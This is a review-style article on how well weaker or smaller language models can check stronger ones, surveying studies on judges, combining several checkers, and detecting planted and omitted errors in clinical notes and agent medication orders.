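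A checker's usefulness depends on how closely it is related to the generator, as well as on the strength of both models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the generator's overall accuracy. The benefit was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B have the same developer, so their relatedness may explain some of the low 17% figure.

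### Small judges that can see the answer

Small models do much better as judges when they receive the correct answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and a solution from a generator with either 32 billion or 8 billion parameters, and decided whether the solution was correct. Every judge was smaller than the larger generator, but with the reference answer the judges mostly did not need to match its skill.

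The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with the automatic marking 89.6% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, agreed 88.2% of the time, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only 43% when it had to answer in one word. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but they didn't test any larger judges on these questions, so the results show only that some very small judges nearly match somewhat larger ones. They did compare small judges with two large models at rating conversations, a task with no single right answer, and the best small judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of the large models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

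The automatic marking may also have limited the scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they had room to reason. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the test requires. But scores this close from different models could also mean that the marking was wrong on many of the same items.

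Even with the reference answer available, a persuasive solution could mislead a small judge. Qwen2.5-3B scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems when it gave a one-word verdict, but 86% when it reasoned first. Most of the extra errors were on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer, because the model followed the steps instead of checking the answer. Reasoning helped on some other tasks, raising Qwen3-4B's score from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

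Other judges could mislead a correct judge too. In one experiment, three judges gave independent verdicts, then read and criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. The group accepted a unanimous verdict, or the majority's if they still disagreed. With three copies of Qwen3-4B, the judge that was right at first gave way to its peers in 35 to 40% of the cases where they initially disagreed. Accuracy fell from 87.8% for a single copy to 87.0% for the group. A mixed group of three different small models scored 84.5%, more than three points below its best member. (This is a discussion among judges, not a debate in which two models argue before one judge.)

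Voting without discussion did no harm but barely helped. The best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The judges shared most of their apparent errors, though some of these may have been mistakes in the marking.

### Combining many weak checkers

Checkers' votes can be more useful if better checkers get more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), describes Weaver, a system that uses many checkers to choose the best of several answers to the same question. In the main experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, and 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them.

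Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across mathematics and reasoning tasks, a gain of 14.5% over taking the generator's first answer, 13.5% over taking its most common answer, and 17.1% over using a plain average of the checkers' scores. Averaging the scores was therefore worse than ignoring the checkers and taking the most common answer. The best and worst checkers differed by up to 37.5% in how often they picked a correct answer, so the poor ones made the average less reliable.

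Checkers can be weighted by testing them on many answers that people have already marked. With all the data marked, weighted combinations beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average when Saad-Falcon and colleagues set the weights from only 1% of the marked data. Weaver needs the same 1%, about five to ten questions with known answers, but uses it only to estimate how often the generator is right. It estimates each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree.

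Let π be the share of the generator's answers that are right, *a* the chance that a checker passes a right answer, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one. If checkers *i* and *j* make their mistakes independently, then

share of answers both pass = π·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − π)·bᵢ·bⱼ

The left side can be measured without any marking. Each pair of checkers gives one such equation, and each checker's own pass rate gives another. Thirty-three checkers would give 561 equations for 66 unknown values of *a* and *b*, so Weaver searches for the values that best fit the equations. It also discards checkers that appear too poor to help.

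The method's weakness is that it assumes the checkers make independent errors. If several checkers share a blind spot, they agree more often than independent checkers would, and Weaver can overestimate their accuracy. Kohli's finding that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones suggests this could be a serious problem. Weaver still worked well on the published tasks, and the researchers then trained a single 400-million-parameter model to reproduce its combined scores. The small model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. This result shows that a small checker can be useful after learning from larger ones, but not that it could have learned to check without them.

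### Whether the results carry over to medicine

The results so far come from mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues expect theirs to hold wherever people can reliably define and check correctness, which would include many dose calculations but not a contested diagnosis. For the results to carry over to clinical work, the checker would also need all the relevant facts. A mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, but an extract from a patient's chart may not mention that the patient's kidneys are failing. A stronger generator's clinical errors would also have to be as internally consistent as its mathematical ones. This seems likely when the generator misreads a patient's history. Consistency matters less for an invented lab value, because a checker can look up the value however well it fits the rest of the note.

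SLMJury's results would apply only where the checker has a trusted reference, such as a hospital protocol that sets the dose. Weaver would need several candidate answers for each patient, some cases marked by clinicians, and checkers that don't all have the same gaps in medical knowledge.

No published medical study appears to vary the strength of the generator and the checker independently. The closest work either gives both jobs to one model or compares models of similar size. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, by Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), is an example of the first kind. A model reads a short clinical text and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or neither. The same model then checks its own reasoning and revises it if necessary. The 80 test items cover four types of reasoning:

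- whether a treatment caused an outcome
- whether a drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together
- which of several conflicting claims the evidence supports
- how serious and how likely a risk is

Jullien and colleagues report that models were often more accurate at checking than at solving, especially on causes and risks. The main exception was judging whether several clinical details fit together. In one item, an elderly patient with leukaemia receives fludarabine at 120 mg per square metre for 14 days, when the standard is 25 mg for five days. The drug suits the disease, so a model that checks only that match will miss the overdose. In the ordinary runs, checking accuracy on such items ranged from 16% to 49%. On conflicting claims, checking accuracy never exceeded final-answer accuracy by more than half a point.

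The published figures do not support the claim that checking was easier. For all four models and all four types of reasoning, the checker's accuracy is identical to the accuracy of the model's first answers. It looks higher only against the final answers, because revision sometimes made them worse. The largest differences are on risk questions in runs where the researchers told the model which type of reasoning to use:

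| Model | Checker's accuracy | First answers | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The study counts a check as correct if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If a checker accepted everything, its score would equal the accuracy of the first answers, so these scores don't show that the checkers can find errors. The exact halving after revision for three of the models may also point to a mistake in how the researchers processed or reported the results.

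Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Verification Mirage*. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets and then check their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, which is a sensitivity of 29%. In a comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. Tests on everyday images could therefore greatly overestimate a checker's sensitivity on medical ones.

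Each model also checked the other models' wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six were more lenient towards their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how easy each error was to accept. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had made it. A checker that accepts half of another model's errors would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own. This suggests that using a different model as the checker should help in medicine, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But all six models were small, so the study can't show how well a weak checker would catch a much stronger generator's errors.

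When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the question again, it repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. A narrower test worked better. When the second attempt disagreed with the first, they asked the model about the one visible feature that would distinguish the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on, without showing it either answer. This test caught 24% of the wrong answers that the first check had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. In the experiment, where wrong answers were common, it corrected 2,809 verdicts and reversed 1,064 that had been right. If only 10 of every 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, a test with the same rates would catch about two errors and overturn about 120 correct answers.

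## Tests with planted errors in notes and medical orders

Medical researchers usually test checkers by planting a known error in a correct note or a correct record of an agent's actions, then seeing whether the checker finds it. These tests can show which kinds of error a model tends to miss, but not how a weak checker copes with a stronger generator, because a person or a program makes the errors and there is no generator whose skill can be compared with the checker's.

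### One wrong sentence in a note

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the first public test of this kind, with 3,848 short clinical texts. Most come from medical exam questions. Annotators with medical training wrote the right answer into the patient's story to make a correct note, and a wrong answer to make a faulty one. In one story, a young man collapses while pitching a baseball game, and the examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The faulty note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. In half of them, medical students replaced a correct term with a similar but wrong one.

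The checker reads one note at a time, without the patient's record. It is told that the note is either correct or contains one error, in the diagnosis, the next step, the treatment, the drug or the organism causing an infection. Of the 925 test notes, 51.3% contain an error, so a checker that flagged every note would be right that often. In the first round of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 70.2% of notes, OpenAI's o1-preview on 67.5% and the small GPT-4o-mini on 60.9%. Two doctors who judged part of the test set scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

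Claude and o1-preview had similar accuracy, but o1-preview flagged far more notes. Across the five error types, it flagged about 95% of the faulty notes. Given its overall accuracy, it must also have flagged about 62% of the correct ones. Claude flagged about 63% of faulty notes and 22% of correct ones. If 5% of notes contained an error, about 13% of Claude's flags and 7.5% of o1-preview's would be right.

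Better prompts have since raised the scores. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads a checker's mistakes on training notes and rewrites the checker's prompt.

| Checker | Accuracy with original prompt | Accuracy with optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 78.5% |
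| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% | 51.4% |

With an optimised prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than GPT-5 did with the original prompt. This is encouraging for hospitals that must keep patient data on site, because they need the strong model only while developing the prompt. But the optimised prompt helped GPT-5 just as much, so the difference between the two models barely changed. The smallest model did no better than it would have by flagging everything.

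Using several copies of a model can also help. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two copies to examine each note separately and a third to settle any disagreement. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.0% for Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, and from 53.9% to 69.5% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's starting accuracy is seven points below the figure Ben Abacha and colleagues reported, so part of its gain may come from a weak baseline. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

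### Judging both versions of a note

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) paired each faulty note with a correct version that differed by a single sentence. A checker got credit only if it flagged the faulty note and passed the correct one, which exposed checkers that find errors only by flagging nearly every note. The checker received each note separately, with no indication that another version existed.

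One study tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 680 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version containing an error. The pairs came from the exam-based part of MEDEC, the English and Chinese sets in *MedErrBench* (2026), and a Japanese collection. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. The best, Qwen3-32B, got 28.0% of pairs right, and the worst, Gemma 3-4B, got 4.6%. Larger models usually did better, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 12.1% while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 17.0%.

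Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, on the MEDEC pairs. It judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model on that set.

A model can score below 25%, the score expected from a coin, and still be better than a coin at finding errors. Twins share nearly all their text, so a model tends to give both the same verdict. A coin gives them different verdicts half the time, and in half of those cases it flags the correct note and passes the faulty one. A fairer comparison is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a coin. MedGemma 27B got 23.1% of pairs right, slightly below the coin's score, but it flagged 61% of faulty notes and 44% of correct ones, a difference of 17 percentage points. The difference was 21 points for Qwen3-32B and 1 point for Gemma 3-4B. Most of the open models could therefore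 tell the twins apart a little, but not nearly well enough for clinical use.

Zhang and Beheshti found that F1, a common summary score, hid these failures. F1 combines the positive predictive value (PPV) and the sensitivity, *s*, in one number:

F1 = 2 × PPV × s / (PPV + s)

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV), and neither gives any credit for passing a correct note. When half the notes are faulty, a checker that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a PPV of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A checker that flags 60% of faulty notes and 30% of correct ones is clearly more useful, but its F1 is only 0.63. On the MEDEC pairs, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest paired scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

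The models, which had to quote the text they flagged as wrong, often quoted the right sentence. Zhang and Beheshti compared the quotations with the planted errors in pairs where a model had flagged both the faulty note and its correct twin. On MEDEC, the quotation from the faulty note matched the faulty sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a randomly chosen sentence. But in 38% of these pairs, the model also flagged the corresponding sentence in the correct note. For example, a checker might flag *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the wrong cause of an infection in one note and *Haemophilus influenzae* as the wrong cause in its twin, although one of them must be right.

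Finding the sentence with the planted error may be easier than recognizing the error. A note made from an exam question often has one sentence that states the main conclusion, and a model could quote that sentence without noticing anything wrong. A flag that quotes a specific sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence contains an error.

The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the language of the notes and the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. When the prompt told models to pass a note when in doubt, seven of the 15 models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one test set. Llama 3.1-70B got between 9% and 45% of one set's English pairs right, depending on the prompt and whether it sampled its words at random. A hospital would need to measure its checker's error rates on its own notes,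 and again whenever it changed the prompt.

### Errors in an agent's orders

Several of the same models did much better when they could compare the work with the patient's record. In Zhang and Beheshti's tests, Qwen3-32B flagged 69% of faulty notes and 49% of correct ones. In Ghafouri's experiment, where it judged agent runs, it flagged 89% of the faulty runs and 5% of the correct ones. The agent's log contains the lab result that should determine the order, so the judge mostly has to compare values. To check an exam-based note, it has to use medical knowledge to decide whether a diagnosis fits.

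Ghafouri's 416 planted errors fall into eight types. The table shows how many errors a majority of the six judges caught and how many a rule-based program caught.

| Planted error | Number | Majority of judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| Order that ignores the lab result | 60 | 85% | 100% |
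| Skipped lab test | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 87% | 71% |

The final answer alone was no use to the judges. Adding the agent's queries and orders helped considerably, but the judges still flagged about 40% of correct runs. When they also received the record system's replies, their false-alarm rate fell to 7% and their paired score (here, sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate) rose by 0.39.

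Adding the agent's own reasoning to the checker's input brought no further improvement. It lowered the paired score for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a wrong number looks more believable inside a coherent explanation. A developer could therefore leave the reasoning out, which would also save some computation.

The hardest errors to catch were misreported values, where the agent stated a number that contradicted the record system, such as a potassium of 3.7 when the system had returned 3.1. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the mismatch but let it pass. More capable judges might not solve this problem, but clearer instructions might, such as telling judges that any mismatch with the record makes a run unsafe.

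Using more judges improved the results only slightly. The best single judge had a paired score of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. The judges missed many of the same errors, which limits how much combining them can help.

Adding a rule-based program helped much more. Ghafouri's program checks that the orders are for the right patient, that the required lab tests came first, that the dose follows the rule, and that the reported values and actions match the log. It missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the judges caught all of those. Together, the program and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so that both missed must all have been misreported values, because for every other type of error, either the program or the majority vote caught every case.

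The 97% figure comes without a fair false-alarm rate. Ghafouri kept a run as a correct original only if the program had already passed it, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of the originals. The program also needs a written rule for every kind of task. Writing one is practical for potassium replacement, but much less so for deciding whether to refer a patient.

If 1% of real runs were faulty, about 25% of the best judge's flags would be right. If 1% of notes were faulty and Qwen3-32B checked them without a record, only about 1.4% of its flags would be right at the error rates Zhang and Beheshti measured, which is hardly better than picking notes at random.

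### Facts missing from a note

Some of the errors in Ghafouri's test involve missing steps, but MEDEC contains no omissions. This is a serious gap because omissions are common in notes written by AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors.

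Researchers built a test from consultation transcripts and carefully completed notes. In 293 pairs of notes, one note lacked a fact that the other contained, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In another 202 pairs, one note had an added or altered fact. A GPT-family model scored each note against the transcript, using eight versions of a simple prompt. Guessing would give the faulty note the lower score in 50% of pairs. The model did so in 79 to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50 to 63% of the pairs with omissions.

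The missing fact was in the transcript, so the judge had the information it needed to catch the omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. The judge can compare a false statement in the note with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to compare.

Simple changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy, the judges flagged 40 to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly. Rewriting the prompts with GEPA, which had worked well on MEDEC, produced no improvement that held up on new consultations. The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first, which turned out to matter.

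Detection improved when the judge checked one fact at a time. The more elaborate of two successful methods works as follows:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

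This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It found 40% of the omissions that were graded critical. Each flag also includes the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, so a clinician can check for it without rereading the whole note.

Both the list of facts and the separate verdicts improved accuracy. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly. Giving it the list raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

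The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt and gives the model room to reason. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones, and cost about 5 cents per note, versus 45 cents for the first method. But it returns only a score, so the clinician has to search for the problem. GEPA generated this prompt in an earlier experiment, where it seemed useless because the judge had no room to carry out the instructions.

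Neither method found omissions reliably, and both nearly always failed when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, an allergy might be missing from the history but appear in the reasoning behind a prescription. The first method caught none of 57 such cases, and the second caught four. These omissions may be less dangerous than a complete loss because a clinician who read the whole note could still find the fact, but one who looked only in the usual place would miss it.

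Fact-by-fact checking has its own weakness, because it tests whether a note contains the right facts and can therefore miss invented ones. When the researchers scored notes by the share of facts present, the first method correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with added or altered facts, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge. A developer who used the method would need to run a conventional check as well.

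A better model might reduce the need for these methods. With a simple completeness prompt, a Gemini model flagged 19 to 21% of notes with omissions and 1 to 4% of complete notes. This model always reasons before answering, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model itself. Fox and colleagues did not test small models, and it is unclear how well a small model could list the facts or check them.

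### Medical training and the two kinds of test

MedGemma 27B is a version of Gemma 3 27B with additional medical training. It got more than twice as many of Zhang and Beheshti's pairs right, 23.1% compared with 10.2%. On Ghafouri's agent runs, however, it had the lower paired score and missed some of the tenfold overdoses. The error rates explain part of this apparent conflict:

| Share flagged | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
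|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 85% | 61% |
| Correct notes | 79% | 44% |
| Faulty agent runs | 85% | 78% |
| Correct agent runs | 3% | 3% |

MedGemma flagged fewer faulty cases than Gemma 3 in both tests. On notes, it also raised far fewer false alarms, because Gemma 3 had flagged nearly everything. On agent runs, Gemma 3 had few false alarms to begin with, so MedGemma's lower flagging rate only added misses.

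Medical knowledge probably matters as well. A checker needs it to judge whether a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, but needs much less of it to notice that an order is ten times the dose a stated rule gives. In Zhang and Beheshti's study, the medical version beat its general counterpart in four of five matched pairs. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including MEDEC, and also found that medically trained models generally did better than their general counterparts. Most of those benchmarks test medical knowledge and reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would read an agent's log.

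The evidence for a disadvantage on orders is weaker, because it comes from one pair of models in one simulated record system and the difference in paired scores was modest. A hospital that prefers a medical model could also run a rule-based program, which would catch the overdoses that MedGemma missed.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Test notes usually contain one planted error and are otherwise correct, but real notes are messier. When Fox and colleagues ran their two successful methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission, the first method's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4% and the second's from 6.2% to 44.2%. Both also caught more of the omissions, because they flagged far more notes, with or without omissions. The first method judged an average of two facts to be missing from each real note, compared with about one in the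 test pairs. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the reviewers overlooked.

After Fox and colleagues chose a new threshold on the real notes, the second method caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. About 15% of the full set of notes (87 of 565) had a confirmed omission, so at these rates slightly more than half of the flags would be correct. That could be useful in a clinic, but the method would still miss about two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

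The way researchers plant an error can also make it easier to find. In MEDEC's hospital notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This ensures that a careful reader can identify it. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' wrong answers contain fewer contradictions and that checkers miss them more often. If clinical errors follow the same pattern, checkers will catch a larger share of the errors in MEDEC's hospital notes than in a strong generator's work.

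The exam-based notes have different problems. Models may have seen the original questions in training, which could explain why GPT-5 scored 81.6% on these notes with its optimised prompt and 72.9% on the hospital notes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes, so prior exposure cannot be the whole explanation. The answer key is also debatable in places. In one note with a planted error, a woman with heartburn and anaemia has a stool test for hidden blood, and the answer key gives endoscopy as the correct choice. One of the doctors marked this note as correct, and the other objected to something else. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI agents search document collections, reuses MEDEC but leaves out 966 texts, almost all about management, treatment or drugs, because such questions are more open-ended. It also leaves out 48 texts that refer to a missing figure.

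Ghafouri's errors are easier to define, but many of them are artificial too. Of the 34 correct runs that contained a medication order, 32 were scripts based on the benchmark's solutions, because suitable agent runs were scarce. The rule-based program found nine natural errors among 587 unaltered agent runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In each, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the lab result that would justify the decision.

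None of these studies had a weaker model check a stronger model's mistakes, so they don't show which errors such a checker would face. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in realistic record systems, gives some indication. It found that two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, have similar clinical reasoning but differ in how faithfully they use the record. Opus described one patient as taking no drug to reduce stomach acid, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. In other cases it left out a required number or covered only part of a checklist. GPT-5.5 made the same kinds of mistakes on other tasks.

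Misreported facts and omissions are also the errors that model judges were worst at catching. A majority of Ghafouri's judges caught only 35% of misreported values, and Fox and colleagues' ordinary judges could hardly tell a note with an omission from a complete one. If strong agents mostly make these two kinds of errors, a checker that is good at catching swapped diagnoses and tenfold doses could still miss most of their errors.

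## Small models trained to check medical reasoning

Most of the checkers in these tests were general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train a small model only to check medical reasoning. These models find planted errors much more reliably, but they help far less with the mistakes models make on their own.

Training starts with medical questions that have known answers. A generator answers each question many times and writes out its reasoning, which produces a mix of right and wrong answers. The developer labels each one accordingly, and the checker learns to predict the label from the question and the reasoning. The checker needs the known answers only during training, so it can later check reasoning without them.

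A label can cover a whole answer or a single reasoning step. Whole-answer labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each final answer with the key, but they miss faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Step labels show where the reasoning went wrong but are harder to produce. One automatic method labels each step by restarting the reasoning from it several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MedPRMBench* that this method undervalues sound early steps when the reasoning goes wrong later. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead retrieved guidelines and other medical documents and had a language model judge each step against them. They then trained a small model on those judgements to score steps.

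### A checker that searches while it judges

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a checker called Med-TIV that can look things up. It learns by trial and error from whole-answer labels:

1. The checker reads a question and a worked answer, and starts to write an analysis.
2. When it needs a fact, it writes a search query. A search engine returns the three closest matches from about 24 million extracts of research abstracts and textbooks. The checker can search as often as it likes.
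3. It gives a verdict of 1 if the reasoning has no errors and 0 if it has any.
4. The training program repeats this several times on the same answer. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and the output follows the required format. A wrong verdict earns nothing.
5. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely.

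If five of eight attempts reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.625, so each right attempt scores +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. If all eight attempts agree, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that case. The program therefore discards such cases and draws new ones until it has 20,000, so the training gets harder as the checker improves. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first.

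To test the checker, the paper had a generator answer each exam question up to 32 times and took the most common answer among those the checker did not reject. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the generator, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 75.3% on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, and from 12.2% to 16.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. The paper gives these gains as 23.5% and 32.0%, which are relative figures. The absolute gains are 14.3 and 3.8 percentage points.

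Part of the gain comes from choosing the most common answer, which doesn't require a checker. How much the checker added depended on how strong the generator was. Med-TIV was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 70.9% on MedQA before this training.

| Generator | Single answer | Most common answer | Most common accepted answer | Checker's starting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% | 10 points higher |
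| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% | About equal |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 2 points lower |

In the main result, the checker was a stronger model than the generator. Qwen2.5-32B was the only generator that clearly outscored the checker, and using the checker with it improved on simple voting by 0.7 percentage points. That is nine of the 1,273 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

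Accuracy ended up at 75 to 76% with all three generators. This may be because Med-TIV mostly works out the answer itself and rejects anything different, so its own medical skill limits the result. The remaining questions may also be too hard for any of these models.

A checker that started as Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as the weakest generator, gave a more encouraging result. It raised accuracy to 72.4%, six points more than voting alone. A checker can evidently learn something useful without starting out more skilled than the generator, but this doesn't show that it could catch a much stronger generator's errors.

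Med-TIV also needed fewer answers to choose from, reaching 72.1% on MedQA with four per question, while Med-PRM reached 70.0% with 32. This cuts the generator's work by a factor of eight, but the comparison leaves out the compute used for checking. Med-TIV writes an analysis of every answer and may search several times, whereas Med-PRM only produces scores.

### Checking one step at a time

Reasoning can contain a serious error and still end in the right answer. In one example from MedPRMBench, the reasoning includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker of some tumours. Two later steps rely on that result, but the final diagnosis is correct. A checker trained only on final answers would have no basis for flagging the error.

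MedPRMBench contains 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct line of reasoning and a faulty copy. Language models planted errors of 14 types, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Zheng and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on another 6,870 questions with errors planted in the same way. The table compares these models' performance on the steps in the faulty copies with that of checkers that had no such training.

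| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on planted errors | 76% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on planted errors | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 31% |
| Med-PRM | 84% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 86% | 84% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model caught nearly as many errors as GPT-5.4 and raised about a fifth as many false alarms. When the whole line of reasoning was correct, the smaller model raised a false alarm in only 2% of cases. But unlike GPT-5.4, it had been trained on the same types of error that appeared in the test, so the result shows how well a small model can perform when developers know in advance which errors to expect.

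Med-PRM flagged so many correct steps that it would flag at least one step in almost any ten-step answer. The cutoff may explain some of these false alarms, because Zheng and colleagues flagged every step that scored below 0.5. A lower cutoff would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

Even the trained 8-billion-parameter model missed many omissions. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should come before a diagnosis. Including examples of missing safety checks in the training data raised the share caught by 20 points, compared with replacing them with similar examples of other errors. For missing prerequisites, the gain was only 7 points.

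Without physicians' corrections to the training data, the share of errors the checker caught fell by about 7 percentage points, and false alarms on fully correct reasoning rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. A hospital that trains a checker entirely on machine-made labels might therefore get a noticeably worse one.

The checker also caught 81% of errors planted in expert-written reasoning, but only 69% of those in AI-written reasoning. The two groups came from different question sets, so authorship may not explain the difference. The lower figure is more relevant to a clinical pipeline in which the checker reviews another model's reasoning.

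### From planted errors to natural ones

These figures all come from planted errors. To test the checker on models' own mistakes, Zheng and colleagues had three 8-billion-parameter models answer exam questions 64 times each, then weighted each answer's vote by the trained checker's score. The checker was about the same size as these models. In six comparisons across two question sets, weighting raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points over plain voting, but only one gain was statistically significant. When the checker picked the answer it scored highest, accuracy was lower than with plain voting in five of the six comparisons. The checker was therefore a poor guide to which of the models' own answers was right, despite its excellent results on planted errors.

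*EviGen* makes a similar comparison with a much larger generator. Its checker, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, reviews written explanations of a patient's risk. For training, the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini corrupted three to seven steps in each of a set of sound explanations, for example by inventing a finding or changing a number. The trained checker scored the sound explanation above its corrupted copy in 98.8% of pairs.

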